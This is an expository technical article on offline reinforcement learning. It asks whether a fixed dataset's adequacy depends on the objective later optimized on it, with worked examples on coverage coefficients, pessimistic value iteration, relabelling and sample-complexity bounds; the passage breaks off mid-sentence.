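# Does a fixed dataset's adequacy depend on the objective later optimized on it?

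## Learning from a dataset that can no longer grow

Offline learning is the training of a decision-making system from a fixed dataset, with no further data collection. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such systems, works by trial and error. The system acts, observes the result and adjusts, and its actions supply the next round of data. In the offline version, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner instead receives a static set of records and must produce the best decision rule it can before anyone deploys it. Health care is a standard motivating case, because nobody wants a half-trained program to experiment on patients. The data need not come from an experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that a company can log the normal operation of a system without changing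 how it makes decisions.

Logs of this sort often remain after their original purpose has ended. Suppose a company has two years of logs from a system it built to be fast. It then writes a safety objective and wants to train on the same logs, because new data would be slow, expensive or dangerous to gather. The logs may have been sufficient for optimizing speed without being sufficient for optimizing safety.

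In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) report that human-labelled safety data can go out of date as safety guidelines change, and that fixing this often means relabelling old data or collecting new data. Only relabelling is possible when a dataset can no longer grow, so whether the dataset is adequate depends partly on which of the two a given objective requires.

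### States, actions and objectives

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. For example, a courier firm's software might tell cyclists which street to follow at each junction. The *state* is the current situation (the junction, the time of day, the weather), and the *action* is the choice of street. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one episode, say twelve junctions in a delivery. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

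A *reward* is a number that training is meant to make large, such as minutes saved. A *cost* is a number that training is meant to keep small, such as the number of cars that pass too close to the rider. The *objective* is whatever training maximizes or limits, which can be a reward, a cost, or a reward subject to a limit on cost. A policy's *value* is its average total reward over the horizon. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) defines a policy's *suboptimality* as the best achievable value minus the policy's own value.

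*Occupancy* is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. For a policy π and a reward r that stays the same from step to step, occupancy and value are

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr(s_h=s,\,a_h=a\mid\pi),\qquad V^{\pi}_{r}=H\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a version with no fixed end, in which a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards and 1/(1−γ) replaces H. In both versions, the reward affects a policy's value but not its occupancy. When the firm switches from minutes to close passes, the streets still lead to the same places, so each policy visits the same junctions as before. The best policy changes, however, and the new one may use streets that the firm's riders seldom took.

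### What followed the actions taken

Each row of the courier log records a junction, the street the rider took, the next junction and the travel time in minutes. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, or mixture of rules, that determined which street the rider took. The log doesn't record what would have happened if the rider had taken a different street.

Ordinary supervised learning does not have this difficulty. A thousand labelled photographs are enough to compute any classifier's error rate on them, because the photographs stay the same whichever classifier is used. A policy, by contrast, affects which situations it later faces. The simplest way round this is to reweight logged episodes to mimic a different policy. Jiang and Xie show that this requires the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action that the other policy might take. If riders always left the depot by the high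 street, the log holds no evidence about the canal path or any junction they can reach only by it, and ten million more deliveries under the same rule would not add any.

Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the people or programs in the log, a policy must act differently from them, and the further it departs from their behaviour, the less evidence the log contains about the result.

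### Imitation, offline reinforcement learning and pessimism

The simplest way to use a log is behavioural cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It uses no reward or cost, so a firm that writes a new objective and clones the same log gets the same policy as before. The objective can matter only earlier, when the firm chooses whom to imitate. Chen and colleagues note that imitation may be enough when the data come close to expert behaviour, but the behaviour has to be expert for the current objective, since a rider who is superb at arriving early may be a poor model for avoiding close passes.

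Cloning is also fragile over long episodes. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2011 result by Ross and others showing that if a cloned policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow as H²ε. If the learner could gather states by running its own policy and obtain the right action for each, the expected number would grow as Hε. With twelve junctions and a 1 percent error rate, that is 1.44 mistakes against 0.12, ignoring constants. The numbers differ because one wrong turn can take the policy to a junction outside the data, where the 1 percent rate no longer holds and mistakes can continue until the episode ends.

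Offline reinforcement learning does use the rewards. For each recorded step, a typical method adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the next state's value. Repeating this passes information from later states back to earlier ones, so the method can combine parts of separate episodes into a course of action that no recorded episode followed in full. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that learns to make a soup with onions and carrots from records of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers.

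A learner that ranks actions by estimated value will favour estimates that happen to be too high, and those tend to rest on few records. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two options. One gives a reward of 1 on average and appears in all but one of the N records; the other gives 0 on average and appears once. Each observation carries noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picks the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large N becomes, because the worse option still has only one noisy record. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, in which the learner ranks policies by a lower estimate of their value, so that poorly covered actions carry a penalty. In the example, it subtracts from each average an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that option. The frequent option keeps nearly all of its score, while the rare one very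 probably falls below zero. For longer episodes, the learner applies a similar penalty to each state-action pair when computing values.

### Relabelling

Old records can be reused for a new objective by *relabelling* them, which means keeping the recorded states and actions and computing new reward or cost labels. The courier firm could use its riders' helmet videos to count the cars that came too close on each street, then replace the recorded minutes with that count. This is valid because the next state does not depend on the reward. A rider who turned left at the church arrived at the bridge, whatever the firm was trying to optimize. For the same reason, relabelling cannot add a record of a right turn at the church if no rider made one.

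How much new reward labels can achieve depends on what the dataset already contains, and *Value Memory Graph* (2022) offers a test of this. The method builds a graph of states and transitions from a dataset without using rewards, then plans on the graph. One experiment on a robot-kitchen dataset used a new reward given only for skills that the original reward had left unused. Success rates rose from 0.7 to 69.7 percent on one skill and from 3.7 to 88.3 percent on another, but only from zero to 7.3 percent on a third. The data evidently already contained the first two skills. The third result could reflect a shortage of useful records or a limit of the method, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

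Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, relabelled data on a larger scale at DeepMind, where they had stored more than 400 hours of robot experience from many tasks. For a new task, people watched a sample of the recordings and drew a curve of the robot's progress over time. A model learned from those curves and assigned rewards to the rest of the recordings. Early reward models sometimes gave high rewards to undesired behaviour, and people typically had to add annotations over two or three rounds. The team also collected new data for the task. An operator first guided the robot through it several times, and a quarter of each training batch came from data specific to that task. The system's success is good evidence that old records are useful for new objectives, but weaker evidence that they are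 enough on their own.

### Labels, events and alternatives

A log that was adequate for one objective can be inadequate for another in its labels, the events it records or the alternative actions it shows. Distinguishing these problems matters in practice because some are much harder to fix than others.

Missing labels are often the easiest gap to fill, but not always. Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for every recorded step, and Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it a strong assumption that a formula will be available to compute these rewards. In many real settings, people have to do the labelling. If the courier firm kept only junctions and minutes, with no video, it cannot recover the close passes and has to measure again. Existing labels can also be wrong for the purpose. In one of Mu and colleagues'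 experiments, some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Relabelling cannot supply events that a dataset never recorded. A log of summer bicycle deliveries, for example, cannot show how a bicycle behaves on ice. Mu and colleagues started from preference data that recorded which of two replies people found more helpful. None of those conversations contained a request for potentially unsafe content, so the data could not show how people would judge a refusal of one. For the safety part of training, the team used a separate set of about 6,700 conversations. Some ended in unsafe requests and others in requests that only looked risky, which the model was supposed to answer.

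In other logs, the right situations occur but the better action is rarely taken. Suppose the courier firm has logged 980 deliveries by the high street and 20 by the canal path, and scores each route from 0 to 1. The high street averages 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the canal path averages 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for safety. As in the two-option example, the noise on each trip has a standard deviation of 1. With its confidence parameter at 0.1, the penalty that Chen and colleagues use is about 0.09 for the high street and 0.66 for the canal path.

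| Objective | High street, lower estimate | Canal path, lower estimate | Pessimistic choice | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.81 | −0.16 | High street | High street |
| Safety | 0.41 | 0.24 | High street | Canal path |

The records and the method are the same in both rows, and every trip has a correct safety label. The learner still makes the wrong choice for safety, because the firm's riders had little reason to try the safer route while speed was the goal. If they had split their trips evenly, the lower estimates for safety would have been 0.37 and 0.77, and the learner would have chosen the canal path. The log lacks *coverage*, which is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data's frequency. Steier (2025)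 writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when this ratio is infinite, no learner can reliably improve its policy without further assumptions.

### What makes a dataset adequate

A dataset is *adequate* for an objective if some method can use it to learn a policy within a stated margin of the best one for that objective. Steier's survey uses the form common in learning theory, which requires the learned policy's suboptimality to be at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. This guarantee must hold in every world consistent with prior knowledge. Otherwise, a method that ignored the data and always answered "canal path" would count as a success wherever the canal path was best.

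Because the log only has to be adequate for some method, the pessimistic learner's failure in the courier example does not by itself make the log inadequate. A learner that simply compared the two safety averages would choose the canal path about 96 times in 100. A log with no canal trips at all would be inadequate. Levine and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Che's survey, five years later, lists several, each of which pairs an assumption about coverage with one about how the learner represents values or the environment.

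Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, solve a simpler case exactly. Their decision-maker chooses once, the total cost of a decision is linear, and the dataset consists of measurements of the unknown costs. Such a dataset is sufficient if any two sets of costs that fit both prior knowledge and the same measurements also have the same best decisions. David Blackwell's 1953 theory ranks one dataset above another only if it allows decisions at least as good for every possible loss function. Because Bennouna and colleagues fix the task first, a much smaller dataset may be enough. For example, if a courier's records show only that the canal path takes three minutes longer than the high street, they establish which route is faster but not whether either takes less than ten minutes, since times of 6 and 9 minutes fit the records as well as times of 12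 and 15.

Their theorem does not cover logs of long episodes, where the effects of each action are also unknown, but its reasoning still applies. If two possible worlds would have produced the same log, and no single policy is close to the best for a given objective in both, the log is inadequate for that objective, and a better algorithm will not change this.

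## How the objective sets the coverage a dataset needs

The concentrability coefficient of a dataset depends on which policies one compares with the data. Older theory compares the data with every possible policy, so the requirement on the data is the same for all objectives. More recent theory compares the data only with the best policy for the chosen objective, so a new objective can change the requirement on the same dataset.

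### Covering every policy

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version of the older condition, which they credit to work by Rémi Munos in 2003. They call a distribution ν over state-action pairs *admissible* if some policy would produce it after some number of steps. If μ(s,a) is the share of the data that falls on a pair, the all-policy concentrability coefficient is the smallest C for which

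$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C\quad\text{for every admissible }\nu\text{ and every pair }(s,a).$$

The reward does not appear in this definition or in the version that *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) attributes to Munos. That version divides the probability of moving to a state by the state's weight in the data and takes the largest such ratio.

A dataset with a small all-policy coefficient C can serve a company that has not yet chosen its objective. Chen and Jiang prove that a standard method, which repeatedly fits value estimates to the data by regression, comes within a fraction ε of the best achievable value with a number of records proportional to C/ε². The result needs a further condition on the functions that the method fits, but it does not assume which policy will be best.

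In some environments, no dataset can make C small. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of choices leads to a different endpoint. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 endpoints, and C is at least that large however the data is distributed. Chen and Jiang use such a tree to show that the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than from a weakness in existing proofs. Every endpoint gives a reward with probability 1/2, except one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. The number of records needed to find that endpoint grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even if the learner can choose its own data.

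By contrast, if the people who recorded a log already knew where the good endpoint was, nearly all their records lie on the path to it, so the log covers that path very well. If a new objective rewards a different endpoint, the log may contain no visits to it.

Chen and Jiang also consider environments that don't branch like this, where the learner receives complicated observations, such as camera images, that come from a small number of underlying situations. In these environments, some data distribution has a C no larger than the number of situations times the number of actions. Deliberately gathering such data before anyone has specified a reward is a separate problem. A company with an old log has only the coverage its behaviour policy produced.

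### Covering the best policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, ask for much less. For any policy π, they define C^π as the smallest number that is at least d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) for every pair. The single-policy coefficient, C\*, is the value of C^π for an optimal policy. With the reward r written out, it is

$$C^{*}_{r}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^{*}_{r}}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},\qquad \pi^{*}_{r}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{r}.$$

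The idea is older than its use with fixed datasets. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out that Sham Kakade and John Langford's 2002 algorithm, which gathers data as it learns, already had an error bound that depended, roughly, only on the optimal policy's visits.

Changing the reward doesn't change the data or the states and actions each policy visits, so it can affect C\* only by changing which policy is optimal. C\* equals 1 when the behaviour policy is optimal for the objective, and Rashidinejad and colleagues call data from such a policy "expert" data.

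### A road log under three objectives

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 decisions by cars in the same situation, with an unclear shape near the kerb. The cars drove on 9,900 times, slowed 90 times and stopped 10 times. Driving on earns a reward of 1 for keeping to schedule, slowing earns 0.9 and stopping earns 0.5. The probability of a collision is 1 in 5,000 for driving on, 1 in 50,000 for slowing and zero for stopping. The objective is the average reward minus the probability of a collision multiplied by a penalty that the company chooses.

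Each decision stands alone here, so there is only one state, and a policy that always slows has an occupancy of 1 on slowing. The coefficient for a policy that always takes the same action is then 1 divided by that action's share of the log.

| Collision cost | Drive on | Slow | Stop | Best action | C\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Drive on | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Slow | 111 |
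| 100,000 | −19 | −1.1 | 0.5 | Stop | 1,000 |

The log is the same in every row. Dividing 10,000 by C\* gives the number of records of the best action, which falls from 9,900 to 90 and then to 10. At their current rate of stopping, the cars would have to make 9.9 million decisions to record 9,900 stops. The all-policy coefficient is 1,000 in every row because "always stop" is one of the possible policies, whether or not it is a good one.

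C\* rises in steps as the collision cost increases, because it changes only when the best action changes. Driving on is best until the cost reaches about 556, and slowing is best from there to 20,000. Raising the cost from 1,000 to 15,000 would therefore change the objective a great deal without changing the coverage requirement, but raising it from 19,000 to 21,000 would multiply C\* by nine. If the cars had never stopped, C\* would be infinite for costs above 20,000 and would still be about 1.01 at a cost of zero.

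The change of objective also affects which learning method makes sense. One crude form of imitation always picks the most frequent action in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in a one-state problem, this method's expected loss shrinks exponentially as records accumulate if C\* is below 2, but the method fails completely above 2. In the road log, the most frequent action is driving on, which is right when collisions cost nothing but loses 1.7 per decision at a cost of 10,000 and 19.5 at a cost of 100,000. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single penalty setting makes a pessimistic learner optimal on both sides of the boundary. A company that tuned the penalty for its first objective may therefore have to tune it again for the second.

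Problems with several steps can be worse, because a different action can lead to states that the log rarely contains. Suppose a car that slows at the first junction reaches a second one that other cars never reach, and the best policy slows there too. If the logged cars slowed 0.9 percent of the time at each junction, only 0.0081 percent slowed at both, so the coefficient at the second junction is about 12,300. If slowing had led to the same road as driving on, the coefficient would have stayed at 111.

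### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

Rashidinejad and colleagues pair their coefficient with a pessimistic algorithm that can be run without knowing C\*. The algorithm is a version of value iteration, the standard procedure for computing each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. For a discounted problem, it works as follows.

1. Split the N records into T + 1 equal parts, where T is log N divided by 1 − γ. Set the value V(s) of every state to zero, and begin with the policy that takes the most frequent action in the first part.
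2. Take the next part. For each state-action pair, compute the average reward r̂ and the observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. Give a pair with no records a reward of zero and an arbitrary guess about the next state.
3. Compute a penalty for each pair from m(s,a), its number of records in this part:

$$b(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\max\{m(s,a),1\}}},$$

where L grows slowly with the number of pairs and with the required confidence.

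4. Score each pair by

$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

5. In each state, find the action with the highest score. If that score is above the current V(s), adopt the action and the score. Otherwise keep the old ones. Repeat from step 2 until no parts remain.

The penalty also indirectly lowers the score of an action that is common in the log but leads to states with few records, because the low values of those states enter the action's score through the last term in step 4.

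Jiang and Xie give a short argument for why this approach depends on the coverage of one policy only. Take a single state. Let R(a) be the true average reward of an action and R⁻(a) a lower estimate that, with high probability, does not exceed it. The learner picks the action â with the highest lower estimate. If a\* is the best action, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a\*), and so

$$R(a^{*})-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^{*})-R^{-}(a^{*}).$$

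The right-hand side of the bound contains only the uncertainty about the best action, a\*. Estimates for the other actions can be very inaccurate without weakening the guarantee. When the objective changes, a different action becomes a\*, and the bound then depends on how well the log covers that action.

The constants in these results are a weak guide to practice. In the one-state version, L contains a factor of 2,000. With three actions and 10,000 records, the penalty for driving on is about 1.5, more than the whole range of rewards the theory allows. Applied literally to the road log, the algorithm would choose the most frequent action under any objective. The theory can still show how the requirement grows with C\* and the other quantities.

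### How many records are enough

For S states and a discount factor γ, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy, on average over possible datasets, once the number of records reaches the order of

$$N\approx\frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{5}\varepsilon^{2}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The requirement is proportional to C\*. With everything else equal, moving from the first row of the road table to the third multiplies it by 990.

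Their lower bound shows that, in the worst case, every method needs at least about S(C\*−1)/((1−γ)³ε²) records. Both bounds grow in proportion to C\* once it is well above 1, so a better algorithm cannot remove this dependence. The bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

When C\* is extremely close to 1, the algorithm's loss shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N, so ten times as much data reduces the loss by a factor of ten instead of about three. A log that is nearly expert for its original objective can lose this advantage when the objective changes.

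Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) closed the gap in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* with two changes to the algorithm, each of which saves a factor of 1/(1−γ). Their version uses all the records in every round instead of splitting them into parts, and its penalty depends on how much the value of the next state varies, so an action with predictable consequences gets a smaller penalty. These changes lower the requirement to the order of SC\*/((1−γ)³ε²), and they prove a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

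For episodes of fixed length H, the bound on the required dataset size improved similarly, from H⁶SC\*/ε² to H⁴SC\*/ε². An earlier method had already reached the better rate, but only for datasets larger than about H⁹SC\*. With H = 12, H⁹ is more than five billion. The new result holds at every level of accuracy.

Li and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function. Their lower bound therefore applies even when relabelling is free and perfectly accurate, because the learner still doesn't know where the actions lead. The bound is a worst-case result. Some environments with a given coefficient need this many records, but a particular log with the same coefficient may need fewer. For example, if the company already knows for certain what happens when a car stops, it needs no records of stopping.

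They also replace C\* with a smaller number, the *clipped* coefficient:

$$C^{*}_{\text{clipped}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^{*}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where d\* is the occupancy of the optimal policy. Suppose there are 100 states, and the new best policy spends 90 percent of its time in one of them. Only 5 percent of the log consists of the right action in that state, so the ordinary ratio is 18. The clipped ratio is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the log covers the other 99 states about as often as the policy visits them, C\* is 18 and the clipped coefficient is about 1.

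Clipping is valid because the bound already contains a factor of S. A pair that makes up 1/S of the data receives about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) records, which is enough for its part in the guarantee, so it doesn't need a larger share. Clipping reduces the coverage needed for pairs that the new policy visits often. It doesn't help with a situation that the policy meets once in 10,000 steps, because that frequency is usually already below 1/S, and a missing pair that the policy needs still makes the coefficient infinite. Li and colleagues warn that real data often lack the structure that makes the clipped coefficient very small.

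### Competing with the best covered policy

So far the comparison has been with the optimal policy. The argument about lower estimates works equally well with any other policy in its place, and Jiang and Xie prove a general version of this. With high probability, a suitable pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any comparison policy π, with a shortfall proportional to √(C^π/N). The guarantee holds for all comparison policies with good coverage, so it remains useful when the log does not cover the optimal one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most about

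$$\min_{\pi}\left\{\,V^{\pi^{*}}-V^{\pi}+k\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}}{N}}\,\right\},$$

where k reflects the scale of the rewards and the length of the problem. A comparison policy can be slightly worse than the optimal one and still give a better guarantee, if the log covers it much more thoroughly.

If the company already knows the collision probabilities from another source, it only needs to estimate the ordinary rewards from the road log. Setting k to 1 is then reasonable if each record has a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the collision probabilities from the log as well would be much harder.

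| Collision cost | C\* | Comparison giving the best guarantee | Guaranteed loss at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | Drive on | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 111 | Slow | 0.11 |
| 21,000 | 1,000 | Slow | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Stop | 0.32 |

At a cost of 21,000, stopping is the best action, but slowing is only 0.02 worse and has nine times as many records. The ninefold jump in C\* at a cost of 20,000 therefore barely changes what the company can expect. At 100,000, slowing is 1.6 worse than stopping, so the learner has to rely on the ten stops. Without them, the best guarantee would be a loss of about 1.7.

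So whether the log is adequate depends on how much loss a company can tolerate. If it can tolerate a loss of 0.2, the log is guaranteed to be adequate for the first three objectives in the table, but if it can tolerate only 0.05, the guarantee covers only the first. The log may still be adequate for objectives the guarantee doesn't cover.

These numbers are rarely possible to calculate for a real log. In a one-state problem, C^π can be calculated from the action counts. With more states, as Jiang and Xie note, it depends on where π leads, which the learner does not know. Their algorithm avoids the problem by keeping every value function that fits the data well enough and scoring each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns to it, which is enough to obtain the guarantee. A company that wants to know in advance whether its log is adequate for a new objective has a harder problem, because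 it knows neither the best policy nor where that policy leads.

### Changes of objective that leave the best policy alone

Some changes of objective cannot affect C\* because they leave the optimal policy the same. The simplest is multiplying the whole objective by a positive number. This scales all losses by the same factor, so the tolerance ε has to be scaled too, but the ranking of policies does not change. Multiplying only the collision cost, which is one part of the objective, can change the ranking, as in the road log example. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the optimal policy the same if all episodes have the same length. If a policy can end an episode early, the constant favors longer or shorter episodes, depending on its sign, and the optimal policy may change.

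Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help a system learn faster. Let Φ(s) be any bounded score for states, such as minus the distance to the destination, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode that never ends, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

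The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the same policies remain optimal. If episodes have a fixed end, the cancellation also requires Φ to be zero at the end. A bonus for approaching the destination with no matching penalty for moving away does not have this form. A car could collect the bonus repeatedly by driving in circles, and the data would then have to cover that unintended policy.

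Even harmless changes to the reward can affect a particular algorithm. For example, shaping may widen the range of the rewards, and the penalty in value iteration with lower confidence bounds grows with that range. The coverage requirement stays the same, but the algorithm's value estimates may become more conservative.

### Returning to the usual states

The coefficient depends on the objective through the optimal policy, but adequacy can also depend on the objective in another way. Discounted and fixed-length objectives give little or no weight to the distant future, whereas an *average-reward* objective concerns the average reward per step over an unlimited time. A policy running that long normally settles into a pattern, and its *stationary distribution* is the share of time it then spends in each state. That share is zero for *transient* states, which the policy eventually stops visiting.

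Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that data covering the stationary distribution of the best policy are not enough for an average-reward objective, even when that policy returns quickly from any state.

The example has two states, which we can picture as a car in its lane and a car on the verge. Each step in the lane earns a reward of 1, and each step on the verge earns 0. Each state has two actions, "stay" and "leave". Staying always succeeds. Leaving the lane succeeds with probability 1/m on each attempt, where m is very large, and leaving the verge succeeds with probability 1/T, where T is moderate. The best policy chooses "stay" in the lane and "leave" on the verge, so its stationary distribution is entirely in the lane.

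Let m be a million and T be 100. Suppose the log has a million records of each action in the lane and 100 records of each action on the verge. The probability that no attempt to leave either state succeeded is about 13 percent. "Stay" and "leave" then look identical in both states, so the learner has to guess. It may choose "leave" in the lane and "stay" on the verge. The car will then eventually leave the lane and never come back, so its long-run average reward will be 0, while the best policy earns 1.

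The damage comes from not knowing how to return from the verge, and records from the lane contain no information about how to do that, however many there are. The guess about the lane does little harm by itself, because a policy that tried to leave whichever state it was in would spend only about one step in 10,000 on the verge.

For a discounted objective, the same bad guess hardly matters. With γ = 0.99 and a car that starts in the lane, the best policy has a value of 100 and the bad one about 99.99. Both cases have the same log, reward at each step and best policy. They differ only in how the objective adds up rewards over time, which makes the log adequate for the discounted objective but unreliable for the other.

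Earlier guarantees for average-reward problems required coverage of only the stationary distribution. But they also depended on how long the slowest of all possible policies takes to settle into its long-run behavior. In examples like this one, that time grows with m, so the guarantees become vacuous. Zurek and colleagues wanted a guarantee that depends only on the best policy, which requires some transient data.

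The extra data needed is limited, and it depends on the hitting time, which is the best policy's average time to reach a suitably chosen central state from whichever state takes longest. In the example, the hitting time is T. Their algorithm needs data in proportion to the stationary distribution. It also needs records of the best policy's action in every state, and the number per state is roughly the square of the hitting time. With T = 100, that is on the order of 10,000 records per state, before constants and logarithms. This extra number grows at most logarithmically as the company asks for more accuracy, whereas the number of records from the usual states has to keep increasing. Their lower bound shows that a number proportional to the hitting time would not be enough in general, so the requirement cannot be much smaller than the one they prove.

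## Coverage when values are generalized across states

The coefficients so far compare a policy with the data one state-action pair at a time, so they aren't useful in large problems. A car's camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every state that a new policy visits is missing from the log, and the coefficient is infinite for every objective. The learner has to apply what it observes in one state to others, which it does through a *function class*, a set of candidate value functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent. Records from one street can then rule out candidates that also make wrong predictions about other streets.

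### Coverage in features

The simplest class is linear. It describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers φ(s,a), called *features*, and predicts the pair's value as a weighted sum φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where the learner estimates the weights θ. Let w be the average of φ(s,a) over a policy's occupancy, and let Σ be the sum of φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ over all records. Under conditions discussed below, the uncertainty about the policy's value is proportional to

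$$\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w}.$$

Suppose a city has 50,000 streets, and the courier firm gives every main road the features (1, 0) and every back street (0, 1). The firm's log contains 1,000 records of main roads and 10 of back streets, so Σ = diag(1000, 10). The fastest policy uses only main roads, and the safest uses only back streets.

| Objective | Best policy's w | wᵀΣ⁻¹w | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
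| Speed | (1, 0) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Speed with some weight on safety | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.0018 | 0.04 |
| Safety | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The log covers at most 1,010 of the 50,000 streets, but it covers the fast policy's features well. For the safe policy, a million more records of main roads would leave the uncertainty at 0.32, while 990 more records of back streets would reduce it to 0.03. In the middle row, back streets make up a tenth of the policy's choices but account for more than half of its squared uncertainty.

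Counting records feature by feature can miss a gap in coverage. Suppose the features are instead +1 for a fast street and −1 for a slow one, and +1 for a busy street and −1 for a quiet one. A thousand records come from streets that are fast and busy or slow and quiet, and ten come from streets that are fast and quiet or slow and busy. The log may then contain hundreds of records from fast streets and hundreds from quiet ones. But a policy that chooses fast, quiet streets has an uncertainty of 0.32, compared with 0.03 for one that chooses fast, busy streets, because high speed and heavy traffic almost always occur together in the log.

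The formula uses only the policy's average features, which Jiang and Xie describe as a notable improvement over requiring coverage of every direction the policy visits. For example, a courier who returns to the depot climbs as much as they descend, so an error in the estimated effect of gradient cancels over the trip. The estimate of the policy's total value is then accurate, but the estimates for individual uphill and downhill streets may still be wrong, and guaranteeing their accuracy requires stronger coverage.

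### Value functions that fit one reward only

As with C\*, a new objective changes which w matters by changing the best policy. It can also make the function class unsuitable. A class is *realizable* for an objective if it contains the true value function of that objective's best policy. Suppose the firm predicts values from street length alone, which works for travel time because travel time is proportional to length. Of two equally long streets, one has a cycle lane and no close passes, and the other has four close passes per trip. Every function of length gives both streets the same score, so with equal data from each, the best fit is two close passes for both, however many correctly labelled records the firm has.

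Problems with several steps usually need a stronger condition. For a reward r, the *Bellman update* of a candidate f is

$$(\mathcal T_r f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Bigr].$$

A class of functions is *Bellman complete* if it contains the update of every function in it. Standard methods fit a function to the data, compute its update and fit again, so the class has to represent every intermediate result as well as the final answer. The update depends on the reward, so a class can be complete for one objective but not for another.

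Jiang and Xie cite John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, who showed in 1996 that this procedure can diverge with infinite data, even when a class with one feature contains the true value function. For example, let state A lead to state B and B lead to itself, with a reward of zero everywhere. The class predicts θ for A and 2θ for B, so the correct θ is 0. With equal data from both states, each round of least squares multiplies θ by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 1.08, and after 100 rounds any initial error is about 2,200 times larger.

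A learner can also solve for θ directly. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues analyse one such method, which needs realizability but not completeness, in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026). They take the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones, and measure coverage using the average features a policy would have if that prediction were exact. When the linear class is complete, the prediction is exact and this measure agrees with the usual one.

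In the two-state example, the prediction multiplies the feature by 1.2 at every step, although the true feature never exceeds 2. For a policy starting at A, the coverage coefficient is about 0.6 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.8 and 720 at γ = 0.83, and it becomes infinite at γ = 5/6. The log contains both states equally often in every case, so giving more weight to the future can by itself worsen this kind of coverage.

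A company with a new reward can sometimes repair its function class. In *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022) use a class F for the part of the value that excludes the immediate reward. Given a reward R, the learner adds R to every function in F. The courier firm can do the same if it has a formula for close passes. This accounts for the immediate penalty, but F must still contain a function that predicts the later close passes each choice leads to.

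That second requirement holds automatically in a *linear Markov decision process*, where the probability of each next state is itself linear in the features: P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s′). The expected next-step value of any function g is then

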